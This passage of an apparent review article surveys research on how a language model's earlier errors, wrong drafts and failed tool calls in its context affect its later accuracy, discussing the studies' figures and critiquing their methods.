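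The drop in accuracy could come from the growing context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model's own earlier errors raise its error rate. Because the histories had the same number of turns and the task didn't change, this is good causal evidence, although artificial errors may differ from the ones a model really makes.

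Larger models coped better with long histories. When those histories were error-free, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 were nearly perfect at turn 100. But errors in the history still lowered their accuracy, and this self-conditioning didn't shrink with model size. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at producing the most likely continuation of a text. This fits the Bayesian account, in which a long list of wrong sums is evidence that the next sum will be wrong too.

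### Why reasoning models escape here

When the researchers turned on "thinking" in the Qwen3 models, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. One is that reinforcement learning may have made the models less inclined to continue whatever is in the context. The other is that the context kept only the answers from earlier turns, not the reasoning, and the new reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. A model doesn't need its earlier answers for this task, because the dictionary and all the words remain in the user's messages and it can add everything up again from the start.

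The same Qwen3 models, also with thinking on, lost about 25 points on AIME 2024 when Cheng and colleagues gave them a wrong draft. Both results can be right, because the two contexts differ in several ways:

- Each turn of the running total poses a new, small question, while a draft is an attempt at the very problem the model has to solve.
- A draft contains a method that the model can reuse, while a wrong total is only a number.
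- Cheng and colleagues told the model to check the draft step by step, so its content had to enter the new reasoning. Nothing in the running-total task draws attention to old answers.
- Looking up a number and adding it is easy for these models, while the problems that came with drafts were hard enough for a small influence to change the outcome.

Other results make two of these differences less likely to be the whole explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, lost more than 20 points when Nam and colleagues planted only a wrong answer, so a draft can do harm without containing a method. The instruction to check the draft isn't always the problem either. Qwen3-32B scored 58% on GPQA Diamond with no draft, 34% with a draft and the instruction, and 23% with a draft but no instruction.

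The more plausible explanations left are that the draft addresses the same problem and that the problem is difficult, but no published experiment seems to have varied these two factors separately. The finding that thinking removes self-conditioning is probably most reliable for errors the model doesn't need to consult. Sinha and colleagues also describe their results as observations about current models, not inherent properties of transformers.

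### Wrong values and new mistakes

A model can also carry an old error forward without making a new one. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, studied this in Qwen3-8B with thinking off. In each of 20 runs, the model processed 400 records, one per message. For each record, it had to write a running count, copy a code, add two numbers and flag any code it had already seen. It never got the count wrong in the 8,000 steps.

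Serval then changed a single count, at around step 100, to be 10 too high. In all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number, and its count was still 10 too high about 20 steps later. When a line stating the correct count preceded every later message, the model returned to the right number in all 20 runs, usually after one step.

If a model counting upwards has wrongly written 111, it makes no new mistake by writing 112 next. The scoring in the running-total experiment excluded inherited errors of this kind, but many studies of agents score only the final result, so they don't separate inherited errors from self-conditioning. The two problems may also need different remedies, because supplying a correct value can repair an inherited error but won't necessarily make the model less likely to make new mistakes.

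Error rates can also rise without any errors in the history. In the second half of Serval's runs, the model became about six times as likely to make its first mistake in recognising repeated codes. The rise remained when Serval counted only the steps before a run's first error of any kind, although that left just eight errors on one machine and seven on another. The rise was partly because the late steps were harder. A code can return after 300 steps, for example, only once 300 steps have passed. A model that gets worse over a long session may therefore be facing harder questions.

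When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each message, the count went wrong in all 20 runs. In a later experiment with the same kind of text, a single line gave the correct count just after a run's first counting error. Only four of the 15 runs then stayed correct to the end, while five never recovered and four recovered but relapsed. One correct statement was often not enough to outweigh a record of wrong ones, though the irrelevant text continued and may have caused some of the relapses by itself.

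### Code repair with a placebo

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* found that small code models often return nearly the same program when they can see their failed one. It also measured what this costs. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder attempted 378 short Python tasks. After a failure, a model had up to eight retries in one of four conditions:

- blind resampling, with only the original prompt
- the failed program and a notice saying that it was incorrect, with no details
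- the failed program and the test output, which gave an input on which it failed, the expected result and the actual result
- the failed program and the test output, with an instruction to explain the failure in words before rewriting.

The bare notice works like a placebo in a drug trial. The model rereads its program and tries again, but learns nothing about what went wrong. These are the shares of tasks solved (in %):

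| Condition | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Blind resampling | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Failed program, bare notice | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Failed program, test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| Failed program, test output, explanation | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

Showing models the failed program with only a notice that it had failed lowered scores by 6.1 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 6.9 points at 3 billion. At 7 billion, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The drops probably came from the near-identical retries, since repeating a failed program wastes an attempt.

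Showing the test output improved results by at most 2.6 points over the bare notice, and the difference was not statistically significant at any model size. This is surprising because the failing inputs came from the same tests that scored the program, which should, if anything, have given this condition an unfair advantage. Stronger models may well make better use of test output. Explaining the failure first made the new programs less similar to the old ones, but it never clearly beat blind resampling, and it made the 1.5-billion-parameter model write 5.5 times as many tokens.

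### Another attempt as the control

The experiment also shows how easily an evaluation can make self-repair look effective. With test output, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 68.8% of the tasks, 12.2 points more than on its first attempt. Blind resampling with the same number of retries gained 18.3 points, so retrying with feedback was 6.1 points worse than retrying without it. A researcher who compared only the first-attempt and feedback scores would conclude that the feedback worked.

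The right control for a retry with feedback is therefore a retry without feedback. If the control had no retry, gains from the extra attempts would look like gains from the feedback. Retrying in both conditions also controls for task difficulty, because both start from the same failed tasks.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* also tested whether adding any code to the prompt does harm. Before the first attempt, the prompt included two of the model's own correct solutions to other tasks, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the new task. None of the differences was significant, and the study estimates that any effect is at most 3.5 points in either direction. It concludes that the harm is specific to the model's own failed attempt.

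This conclusion is slightly too strong. Unlike a failed program, the added solutions were correct, belonged to other tasks, and appeared before a first attempt instead of a retry. The result is evidence against the idea that extra code is merely distracting, but it can't show whether a failed program does harm because it is wrong, because it addresses the same task, or because the model wrote it. The harm doesn't seem to require that the model wrote the program itself, since GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate when given drafts that other models had written.

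### How much depends on skill

The study repeated the comparison with two DeepSeek-Coder models and an uncompressed version of the smallest Qwen model. Seeing a failed program worsened weaker models' results more. Across the six configurations, the correlation between first-attempt accuracy and the difference from blind resampling was 0.96. The study again attributes this to the quality of the failed programs.

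Part of the correlation has a simpler cause, which is that weaker models have more failures to retry. Dividing the cost by the share of tasks that the model failed on its first attempt gives the last column here:

| Model | Solved at first attempt (%) | Cost over all tasks (points) | Cost over retried tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 20.1 | 13.8 | 17 |
| Qwen 1.5B, uncompressed | 56.1 | 7.9 | 18 |
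| Qwen 1.5B | 56.6 | 6.1 | 14 |
| Qwen 3B | 59.8 | 6.9 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.8 | 4.5 | 11 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.9 | 1.9 | 7 |

DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Qwen 3B lost about the same amount per retried task, although one solved 20% of the tasks on the first attempt and the other 60%. The two largest models lost less, so skill or size seems to matter, but six configurations are too few to say how.

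### When refinement makes answers worse

Cheng and colleagues also tested a self-refinement loop, in which GPT-OSS-20B solved problems from scratch and each answer became the draft for the next round. Accuracy, averaged over 16 runs, gradually declined. When the model instead sampled independent solutions and a majority vote decided the answer, accuracy rose steadily. Cheng and colleagues note that earlier studies had found a similar decline in models without long chains of thought.

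A majority vote benefits from pooling several answers, so it isn't quite the same control as blind resampling. It is more informative to compare accuracy in later rounds with accuracy at the start of the loop. If the drafts had no influence, each round would be another fresh attempt, and average accuracy would stay level.

The experiments with planted drafts can explain a decline of this kind. On the selected AIME 2024 problems, GPT-OSS-20B was right 51.9% of the time with no draft, 73.1% with a correct draft and 17.5% with a wrong one. If the same rates held for its own drafts, and all problems were equally hard, accuracy *a* would change from one round to the next as

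$$a_{n+1} = 0.731\,a_n + 0.175\,(1-a_n)$$

If the model corrects 17.5% of its wrong drafts and turns 27% of its correct drafts into wrong answers in each round, accuracy would fall from 51.9% to 46.4%, then to 43.3%, and settle at about 39%. The wrong drafts are only part of the reason for this decline. If the model kept every correct draft, accuracy would rise in each round, even if it still corrected only 17.5% of the wrong ones. A refinement loop can therefore work with a model that rarely corrects its errors, as long as the model reliably recognises and keeps correct answers.

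### Conversations that begin with a wrong guess

In ordinary conversations, a model may start with a wrong answer because the user hasn't yet given it enough information. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. If the model answers before the user mentions the melting, it will probably give three hours instead of the correct five.

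When an instruction was split across several messages, performance fell by an average of 39% across 15 models and six kinds of task, compared with giving the whole instruction at once. Putting all the pieces into a single message preserved 95% of the original performance, so the rewording involved in splitting the instruction explains little of the loss. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the others.

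Laban and Hayashi ran each instruction ten times and compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad runs (the 10th). Good runs scored only 16% lower than with the full instruction, so the models could still do most of the tasks. But the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, which would make sense if an early mistake often decided the result.

The timing of the first answer supports the same conclusion. In mathematics and coding, models averaged 30.9 when they first proposed a solution in the first fifth of the turns, compared with 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, and the problems on which models answer early may differ from the others. Final solutions also tended to be 20% to 300% longer than solutions to the full instruction, as one would expect if models kept patching their earlier attempts.

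A smaller test with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o provides better evidence. At the end of the conversation, the user repeated all the pieces in one message and the model made a final attempt. GPT-4o-mini then succeeded on 66.5% of the tasks and GPT-4o on 76.6%, compared with 84.4% and 90.9% when the same pieces came in a new conversation. The old turns lowered the success rates by 18 and 14 points, even though the scoring favored the long conversation by counting it as a success if any answer along the way was right.

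Those old turns contained both the user's scattered messages and the model's wrong answers, so the test doesn't show which caused the harm. In a translation task, the user supplied two more sentences in each turn, and the same two models had to translate everything so far. Their scores barely changed. The earlier translations remained correct as new sentences arrived, which suggests that conversations cause the most harm when later information makes earlier answers wrong. Laban and Hayashi advise users to collect everything they have said and start a new conversation with it.

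### Do failed attempts contaminate the next one?

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, put this idea into a mathematical model of agents. A task has *T* steps, and an attempt succeeds only if every step does. The error rate per step is ε<sub>0</sub> on the first attempt, and rises to ε<sub>1</sub> once a failed attempt is in the context. An attempt then succeeds with probability *p*<sub>0</sub> = (1 − ε<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*T*</sup> at first and *p*<sub>1</sub> = (1 − ε<sub>1</sub>)<sup>*T*</sup> afterwards, and the chance of success within *K* attempts is

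$$P_K = p_0 + (1-p_0)\left[1-(1-p_1)^{K-1}\right]$$

Yang applied this to figures from Verdent, a company whose coding agent solved 76.1% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified (a set of real software issues) on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts were independent, the success rate within three attempts would be 98.6%. Yang's formula reproduces 81.2% when later attempts succeed only 11.3% of the time. If each task takes eight steps, the error rate per step rises from 3.4% on the first attempt to 23.9% on later ones, a factor of 7.1.

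The close fit is no evidence for contamination, because Yang chose *p*<sub>1</sub> to match the one number that the formula had to explain. Differences in difficulty between tasks explain the figures just as well. An agent that always solves about 73% of the tasks, and has about an 11% chance of solving each of the others on every attempt, will solve 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three, even if its failures don't affect later attempts.

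Yang's other results also point to task difficulty as the explanation. Two coding agents that started each retry afresh, USEagent and OpenHands, solved 49.5% and 44.1% of their tasks within five attempts. If the attempts were independent, the expected rates would be 86.7% and 79.0%. These shortfalls are twice as large as Verdent's, even though no failed attempt could have contaminated the context. Yang attributes them to correlated difficulty, but doesn't allow for it in the Verdent figures. The paper's claim that clearing the context always helps follows from its assumption that ε<sub>1</sub> is greater than ε<sub>0</sub>.

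On very hard tasks, refreshing the context may not help agents succeed. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) compared agents with and without a refreshed context, with 20 attempts in each condition and the same limit on model calls. Refreshing the context changed how the agents failed, but successes went from one to zero. The experiment is too small to show that refreshing does harm, but it does show why a change in how agents fail shouldn't count as progress.

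### Agents that repeat a failed call

Agents can get stuck on a single action as well as on a whole solution. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured how likely six small models (up to 1.7 billion parameters) were to write a tool call before and after that call and its error message entered the context. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The task was the same both times, so its difficulty can't explain the rise. However, Gumaan made the failed calls by altering correct ones, so they weren't the models' own mistakes.

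Deleting the failed call and retrying made exact repeats 2.6 times as common in full runs, without changing how often the agents completed the task. The agents used greedy decoding, so they produced the same output whenever they received the same context. A retry needs either some randomness or a change in the prompt to produce a different output. The code-repair experiment sampled its retries at a temperature of 0.8, which makes the choice of tokens fairly random.

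Larger agents seem to behave similarly on benchmarks, though the evidence is much looser. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures on three benchmarks and looked for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake or misjudged their progress because of their own earlier output. They estimate that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). They caution that judging whether a step in such a task was correct is often subjective. The evidence for agents in everyday use is mostly anecdotal. For example, Yang quotes a developers' blog about an agent that kept returning to the same faulty web address after its first attempt failed.

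## When the earlier reasoning is known to be wrong

The small agents that repeated a failed tool call had its error message in their context, but an error message isn't a verdict on the reasoning behind the call. To find out whether a clear verdict on a whole solution is enough to stop models from reusing its flawed reasoning, researchers have either put one in the prompt or looked at what models do after reaching one themselves.

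### Telling the model that the draft is wrong

Cheng and colleagues repeated their experiment with a prompt that called the draft or its final answer "INCORRECT" six times, in capitals. The model still had to look for the fatal error, but the prompt supplied the verdict. It could reuse sound ideas from the draft, though not the final answer. Six open-weight models took all eight tests, including these (accuracy in %):

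| Model | Test | Clean slate | Wrong draft | Wrong draft, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-32B | AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 67.5 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 55.6 | 30.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AIME 2024 | 51.9 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2024 | 66.2 | 43.8 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | GPQA Diamond | 57.6 | 34.2 | 54.9 |
| Nemotron-32B | MMLU-Redux | 67.2 | 32.7 | 80.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Game of 24 | 78.3 | 41.6 | 74.4 |

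Labelling the drafts as wrong raised accuracy in 39 of the 48 combinations of model and test, so part of the harm from unlabelled drafts probably comes from models failing to notice that the drafts are wrong. But accuracy stayed below the clean-slate level in 42 of the 48 combinations. On the four mathematics tests, the label recovered 56% to 78% of the accuracy Nemotron-32B had lost.

The label lowered GPT-OSS-120B's scores on all four mathematics tests, by 8.5 to 21 points. Cheng and colleagues don't explain why. The request to check the draft may be part of the reason, since GPT-OSS-120B's score on AIME 2024 with an unlabelled draft rose from 43.8% to 57.5% when the prompt no longer asked for a check. A model told that the draft contains an error has to find one, and if the real error is subtle, it may change a correct step instead. This explanation is a guess, but the drop in scores is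 a good reason not to assume that a warning is harmless.

Because the prompt forbids copying only the final answer, a model that keeps a faulty method isn't disobeying.

### What the label gives away

On a multiple-choice test, the label rules out one of the options. Suppose that a model with a clean slate picks the right option with probability *p* and the draft's wrong option with probability *q*. If it simply drops the wrong option and otherwise keeps its preferences, its accuracy becomes

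$$\frac{p}{1-q}$$

Nemotron-32B's score on MMLU-Redux would rise from 67.2% to 80.3% if *q* were about 16%, meaning half of its usual mistakes matched the draft. This is plausible because some of the drafts were its own earlier mistakes. The calculation treats all questions alike, but it shows that five of the six models could have beaten their clean-slate scores on this test without learning anything from the draft's reasoning.

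For the same reason, the clean-slate score is too low a baseline. Qwen3-32B scored 54.9% on GPQA Diamond, nearly back to its clean-slate 57.6%. But if half of its usual mistakes there also matched the draft's answer, ruling out that option would have raised the 57.6% to about 73%, so the draft might still be lowering its score by 18 points. A fairer baseline would leave out the draft but tell the model "the answer is not B". In mathematics, ruling out one number among many usually helps less, although it does warn a model that arrives at the same number.

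### When the model reaches the verdict itself

A model might make better use of an error it has found for itself. To check, Cheng and colleagues went back to the runs with unlabelled drafts and kept only those in which the model had correctly written "Incorrect". They compared these with clean-slate answers to the problems that remained (accuracy in %):

| Model | AIME 2024: clean slate | After correct verdict | AIME 2025: clean slate | After correct verdict | GPQA: clean slate | After correct verdict |
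|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-7B | 67.5 | 76.0 | 67.8 | 83.1 | 50.8 | 56.5 |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 93.3 | 78.4 | 80.6 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 49.0 | 55.7 | 53.7 | 55.3 | 43.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.2 | 53.6 | 66.8 | 70.9 | 57.9 | 48.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 28.5 | 51.9 | 43.3 | 44.8 | 25.0 |

Nemotron-7B beat its clean-slate score on seven of the eight tests. GPT-OSS-20B stayed about 23 points below its clean-slate score on three of the four mathematics tests.

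The gains are less impressive than they look, because a correct verdict can be a result of solving the problem. A model may work out the answer first, see that the draft's answer is different, and reject the draft for that reason. Keeping only the runs with a correct verdict then keeps the successes and throws out many of the failures. Let *a* be the model's accuracy over all runs with a wrong draft. If it rejects the draft in every run that it gets right, and in a share *r* of those it gets wrong, its accuracy in the runs that remain is

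$$\frac{a}{a+(1-a)\,r}$$

Nemotron-7B was correct in 52.4% of all its runs on AIME 2025. If it also rejected the draft in 22% of its failed runs, the formula gives 83%, the figure Cheng and colleagues found. So the verdict may not have improved the solutions.

Cheng and colleagues point out this bias. It makes the remaining losses more convincing, because GPT-OSS-20B did badly even in runs selected in its favour. On the same assumptions, it had correctly rejected the draft in about 53% of the AIME 2024 runs that it got wrong. Roughly half of its failures would then come from not detecting the error, and the rest from failing to recover after detecting it.

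Some of those losses may come from the checking rather than the draft's content. GPT-OSS-20B scored 28.5% on AIME 2024 after correctly judging the draft, compared with 41.3% when it wasn't asked to check the draft. Researchers could separate the two causes by asking the model to check and reject a wrong solution to a different problem before it attempts the target problem.

On the Game of 24, by contrast, GPT-OSS-20B scored 41.6% over all runs with a wrong draft but 79.0% in the runs where it had rejected the draft, about the same as its clean-slate score of 78.5%. Even allowing for selection, most of its drop in accuracy on this puzzle seems to have come from failing to notice the error. The models' expressions were generally still closer to the draft than clean-slate expressions were, both when the models had correctly judged the draft wrong and when the prompt told them it was wrong. A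 rejected draft can therefore still influence the solution without making it wrong.

### Doubting a belief and keeping it

Reasoning models also have to deal with their own wrong ideas. In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested models on 125 CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from machines. The models had to click and drag on a screen, for instance to move a sofa around a corner. People solved 94.1% of the puzzles, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 74.1%.

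The researchers then studied the reasoning behind 293 failed attempts by three open-weight models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B. They traced each failure to one decisive wrong belief, such as a misreading of the screen. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the attempts. One of the researchers checked the labels for 50 of them and agreed with 92%.

In 68% of the attempts, the wrong belief appeared within the first two steps. The models questioned it at least once in 89.4% of the attempts but gave it up in only 7.5%. When they switched to the correct belief, it was almost always because the screen showed that the puzzle could no longer be solved.

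A model can doubt its answer without recognising an error, so the 58 attempts in which a model worked out the correct solution are more relevant. In 36 of these, it went back to its first belief. In one puzzle, a model calculated where a falling block would land and stated this as its conclusion, but then submitted the cell it had picked at the start because it wasn't sure how far the block would fall. In Guo and colleagues' earlier terms, these models found a better line of reasoning but didn't adopt it.

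The models often made up evidence for the belief they kept. In 86% of those 36 attempts, the model reported a detail that wasn't in the screenshot, compared with 55% of the 31 attempts in which it never questioned its belief. Invented details were also more common in attempts with longer reasoning, so thinking for longer doesn't reliably prevent them. But the longer attempts may have involved harder puzzles.

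The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out every attempt in which a model corrected an early mistake and succeeded. The figure of 36 out of 58 can't show how often models abandon a correct solution. The models were also unsure what they were looking at, and going back to a first impression when unsure is more reasonable than following an argument one has just refuted.

Other research suggests that reasoning tends to strengthen whatever a model believed first. A Bayesian learner's current estimate should not predict the direction of its next update. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this property as a test, counting a model as entrenched if its first estimate predicts which way further reasoning will move it. The study found entrenchment across models and set-ups, and more on questions from a debating forum than on forecasting questions. On the forecasting questions, more entrenchment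 correlated with less accurate predictions, but this does not show that entrenchment caused the errors.

Models can also leave a false claim uncorrected even when they can recognise it as false. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) tested six frontier systems and two open-weight models on claims they could correct in isolation. When the same claims appeared inside routine tasks, the models failed to correct between 19.3% and 89.6% of them. This is some evidence that frontier systems can recognise an error without acting on it, but pointing out an error is a different task from solving a problem without being influenced by it.

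A model's belief in its answer affects whether it stops there or keeps writing. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) altered internal activations to strengthen or weaken models' belief in answers they had given. On one set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B normally stopped right after its answer 74% of the time. Strengthening the belief raised this to 99%, and weakening it lowered it to 0.2%. A model that keeps writing can retract its answer, although the next answer may be no better.

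### Wrong steps in the model's own reasoning

Researchers can also insert an error directly into a model's chain of thought. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three responses to a wrong step. The model may ignore the step and reason correctly, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer. The first two can both lead to a right answer, so a right answer doesn't prove that the model recognised the error.

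Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, compared how well models recognize unhelpful reasoning with how well they recover from it. They used five versions of DeepSeek's R1-Distill, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, trained to reason using outputs from the larger DeepSeek-R1. In one test, the models judged whether a chain of thought was helpful for a given question. In the other, the researchers placed the same chain at the start of the model's own reasoning and let the model continue.

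The larger models were nearly perfect at recognising a chain that answered a completely different question, but when they had to continue from such a chain, they often failed to return to the real question. Across the different kinds of chain, the largest relative drop in accuracy was 92%. The researchers read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures after short irrelevant openings. In 29 of them, the model stopped to reconsider but only rechecked steps within the irrelevant reasoning. This is close to what Cheng and colleagues mean by a "local judgment".

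Chains that address the right question but get it wrong are more relevant to contextual drag. All the models were bad at recognising these, so they may have failed to recover simply because they didn't notice the errors. Recognition and recovery were also tested in separate runs with different prompts, so even with the irrelevant chains, a model that followed the text hadn't first rejected it in that run. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a wrong solution improved accuracy substantially, but only to about half its normal level at best.

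von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They took correct chains of thought from nine open-weight models, cut each one off at one of five points, and inserted a disruption such as a wrong step or a made-up mathematical fact. Each model then continued its own chain eight times. In most cases the models were almost always right in at least five of the eight, with larger models doing better and early disruptions doing more harm. The price was length: irrelevant and misleading insertions could more than triple the length of the reasoning.

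The two experiments differ in how much the model has to overcome. Yang and colleagues inserted as much as a complete wrong solution, with nothing correct before it. Von Recum and colleagues inserted a single bad step after the model's own correct reasoning, and used only problems that all nine models had already solved. They criticise the earlier set-up as closer to an attack on the prompt than to a model's ordinary reasoning. But their own test may be too easy. One of their printed examples of a wrong step is actually correct. The problem concerns a two-digit number *n* that becomes 12 less than 9*n* when a 5 is placed in front of it, and the "wrong" step amounts to 500 + *n* = 9*n* − 12. If many of the inserted steps were like this, the models had less to recover from than the results suggest.

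Models can even recover without any visible sign of having noticed the error. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into solutions to school mathematics problems. In 55–78% of cases, three R1 models carried the mistake to the end of their reasoning and then gave the correct final answer. They corrected it openly in fewer than 6% of cases. The pattern persisted when the researchers hid the original question, so the models weren't simply solving the problem again.

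Models rarely recovered in this way from their own errors. Phan and colleagues report a rate of 1.9% or less, but this is a share of all problems, most of which the models got right. When the reasoning had gone wrong, the models recovered in 0% to 11% of cases. This is still far lower than for inserted errors, probably because the model wouldn't normally make the inserted errors, while its own come from the same weights it uses to check for them. Experiments with inserted errors may therefore overstate how well models recover in practice.

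The format of the training data can also affect how well a model copes with errors in its reasoning. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve equations. Versions that learned to frequently restate the equation were more accurate, but coped less well when the researchers inserted random operations into their reasoning. They tended to carry a mistake in one restated equation into everything that followed.

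### Detection and calculation in the network

If one part of the network detects errors and another computes answers, a model could succeed at one task and fail at the other. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) found such a separation in four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The models had to judge short solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", in which every sum added two single-digit numbers.

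The judgement depended heavily on "consistency heads", attention heads in the lower to middle layers that respond when the digits of two numbers match. These heads compare the result of the sum with the final answer, so they can detect an error when 16 is followed by 13, but not when both are wrongly given as 16. Qwen2.5-1.5B classified about 60% of the test pairs correctly when the two numbers differed, but only 12% when both were wrong in the same way.

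All four models could still complete the sum correctly every time. But the correct result became readable only in the higher layers, after the check in the middle layers. When Bertolazzi and colleagues copied the state from layer 22 of Qwen2.5-1.5B back into layer 1, the model's accuracy on the consistent errors improved by around 81%.

This explains how a model can compute the right answer and still fail to detect an error, which is the reverse of detecting an error and still repeating it. The order of the layers should also matter less in a long chain of thought, because once the model has written "13", the number is a token in the context that the lower layers can use at the next position.

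There is also evidence that detecting errors and correcting them are connected. Phan and colleagues subtracted the average activations of ordinary runs from those of runs with a silent recovery. The logit lens mapped the resulting "critique vector" to words such as "Wait" and "however" in one model and "wrongly" and "Nope" in another. Adding the vector made models better at identifying mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse. Adding it also led to more correct solutions when the models had extra time to think.

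Researchers have had less success finding a single location in larger models. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) forced models to process a wrong one-word answer to a factual question, then replaced their internal state, one layer at a time, with the state from a run with the right answer. In the two models where the method worked properly, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, no group of layers consistently restored the right answer. None of these experiments tracks what happens when a model judges an answer and then writes a new solution, so they can't show why a model would reject a method and then use it again.

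### Which models follow what they have rejected

GPT-OSS-20B shows the clearest harm from drafts known to be wrong. Its accuracy in competition mathematics and on GPQA Diamond stayed well below its clean-slate level, both when the draft was labelled wrong and when the model had correctly judged it wrong itself, although checking the draft may account for some of the loss. GPT-OSS-120B did badly in mathematics when the draft was labelled wrong, but it beat its clean-slate score on three of the four mathematics tests after judging the draft wrong itself. The Qwen3 models lost about 12 points on GPQA Diamond even after rejecting the draft, while their mathematics results were mixed. For the Nemotron models, there is good evidence that drafts labelled wrong still do some harm, but little evidence that drafts do harm once the models have found the error themselves.

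Cheng and colleagues didn't report results with labels or self-detected errors for GPT-5 or the Gemini models. It is therefore reasonable to worry that the strongest current models still follow reasoning they recognise as wrong, but this isn't an established finding.

GPT-OSS and Nemotron are both transformers, yet one family recovers much better than the other. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training may explain the difference, for example whether a model learned from other models' reasoning. If so, attention lets a rejected draft keep influencing the model, but training largely determines how strong that influence is.

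## Instructions and wording

Most people who use a language model can't retrain it, but they can change the prompt. Which changes are worth trying depends on why a failed attempt in the context does harm. Clearer wording should help if the model treats the attempt as correct, but it may achieve little if the attempt does harm simply by being there.

Gumaan tested both explanations on the small agents that tended to repeat failed tool calls and found that most of the harm came from the text of the call.

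### What a failed call adds to the context

The agents worked in a simulated office and had twelve tools for tasks such as looking up a contact or adding a calendar event. In a typical failure, the agent chose the right tool but gave an argument the wrong name. The software returned an error message, and both the failed call and the message stayed in the context.

Gumaan defines the corrective gain of this record as the drop in the log-probability of writing the same call again:

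$$G = \ln \pi(a \mid C) - \ln \pi(a \mid C, a, o)$$

Here *a* is the failed call, *C* is the context before it, and *o* is the error message. The gain is positive if the record makes the model less likely to repeat the call, which is the reason for keeping the record, and negative if it makes a repeat more likely.

Corrective gain is measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A rise of one nat multiplies a probability by *e*, or about 2.7, and two nats by about 7.4.

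To split the gain into two parts, Gumaan added a context in which the software replied only that it had recorded the call, without indicating whether it had worked. With *o*<sub>0</sub> for this neutral reply, the two parts are

$$\text{copying term} = \ln \pi(a \mid C, a, o_0) - \ln \pi(a \mid C)$$

$$\text{meaning term} = \ln \pi(a \mid C, a, o) - \ln \pi(a \mid C, a, o_0)$$

The copying term measures the effect of having the call in the context at all, and the meaning term measures the effect of the reply reporting a failure. They add up to −*G* because the part with the neutral reply cancels.

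For SmolLM2-1.7B, the largest model, the copying term was 11.67 nats and the meaning term 2.24, so the corrective gain was −13.91, which means a repeat became about 1.1 million times as likely. The factor is this large because it applies to a whole call of about 20 tokens, whose exact wording was very unlikely to begin with. Per token, the rise was 0.71 nats, or a factor of two. With greedy decoding, the model reproduced the failed call exactly in 27% of cases after the failure and in none before it.

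The meaning term was positive in this test, whereas it would have been negative if the model had used the error message as intended. A repeat was about nine times as likely after the error message as after the neutral reply. Gumaan suggests this is because explaining the error requires naming the tool and the argument again.

The gain was negative for all six models, and the copying term accounted for 83% of the effect. In a second test, three of the models repaired short Python programs, with error output from the Python interpreter. For SmolLM2-360M, the copying term was 71.02 nats and the meaning term was −0.67. The model responded to the error in the right direction, but the copying effect was about 100 times as large.

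Copying made similar calls more likely, including the correct one, but the failed call gained more. In the office test, the correct call gained 4.30 nats on average, while the failed call's advantage over it grew by 13.12 nats.

### Rewording the error message

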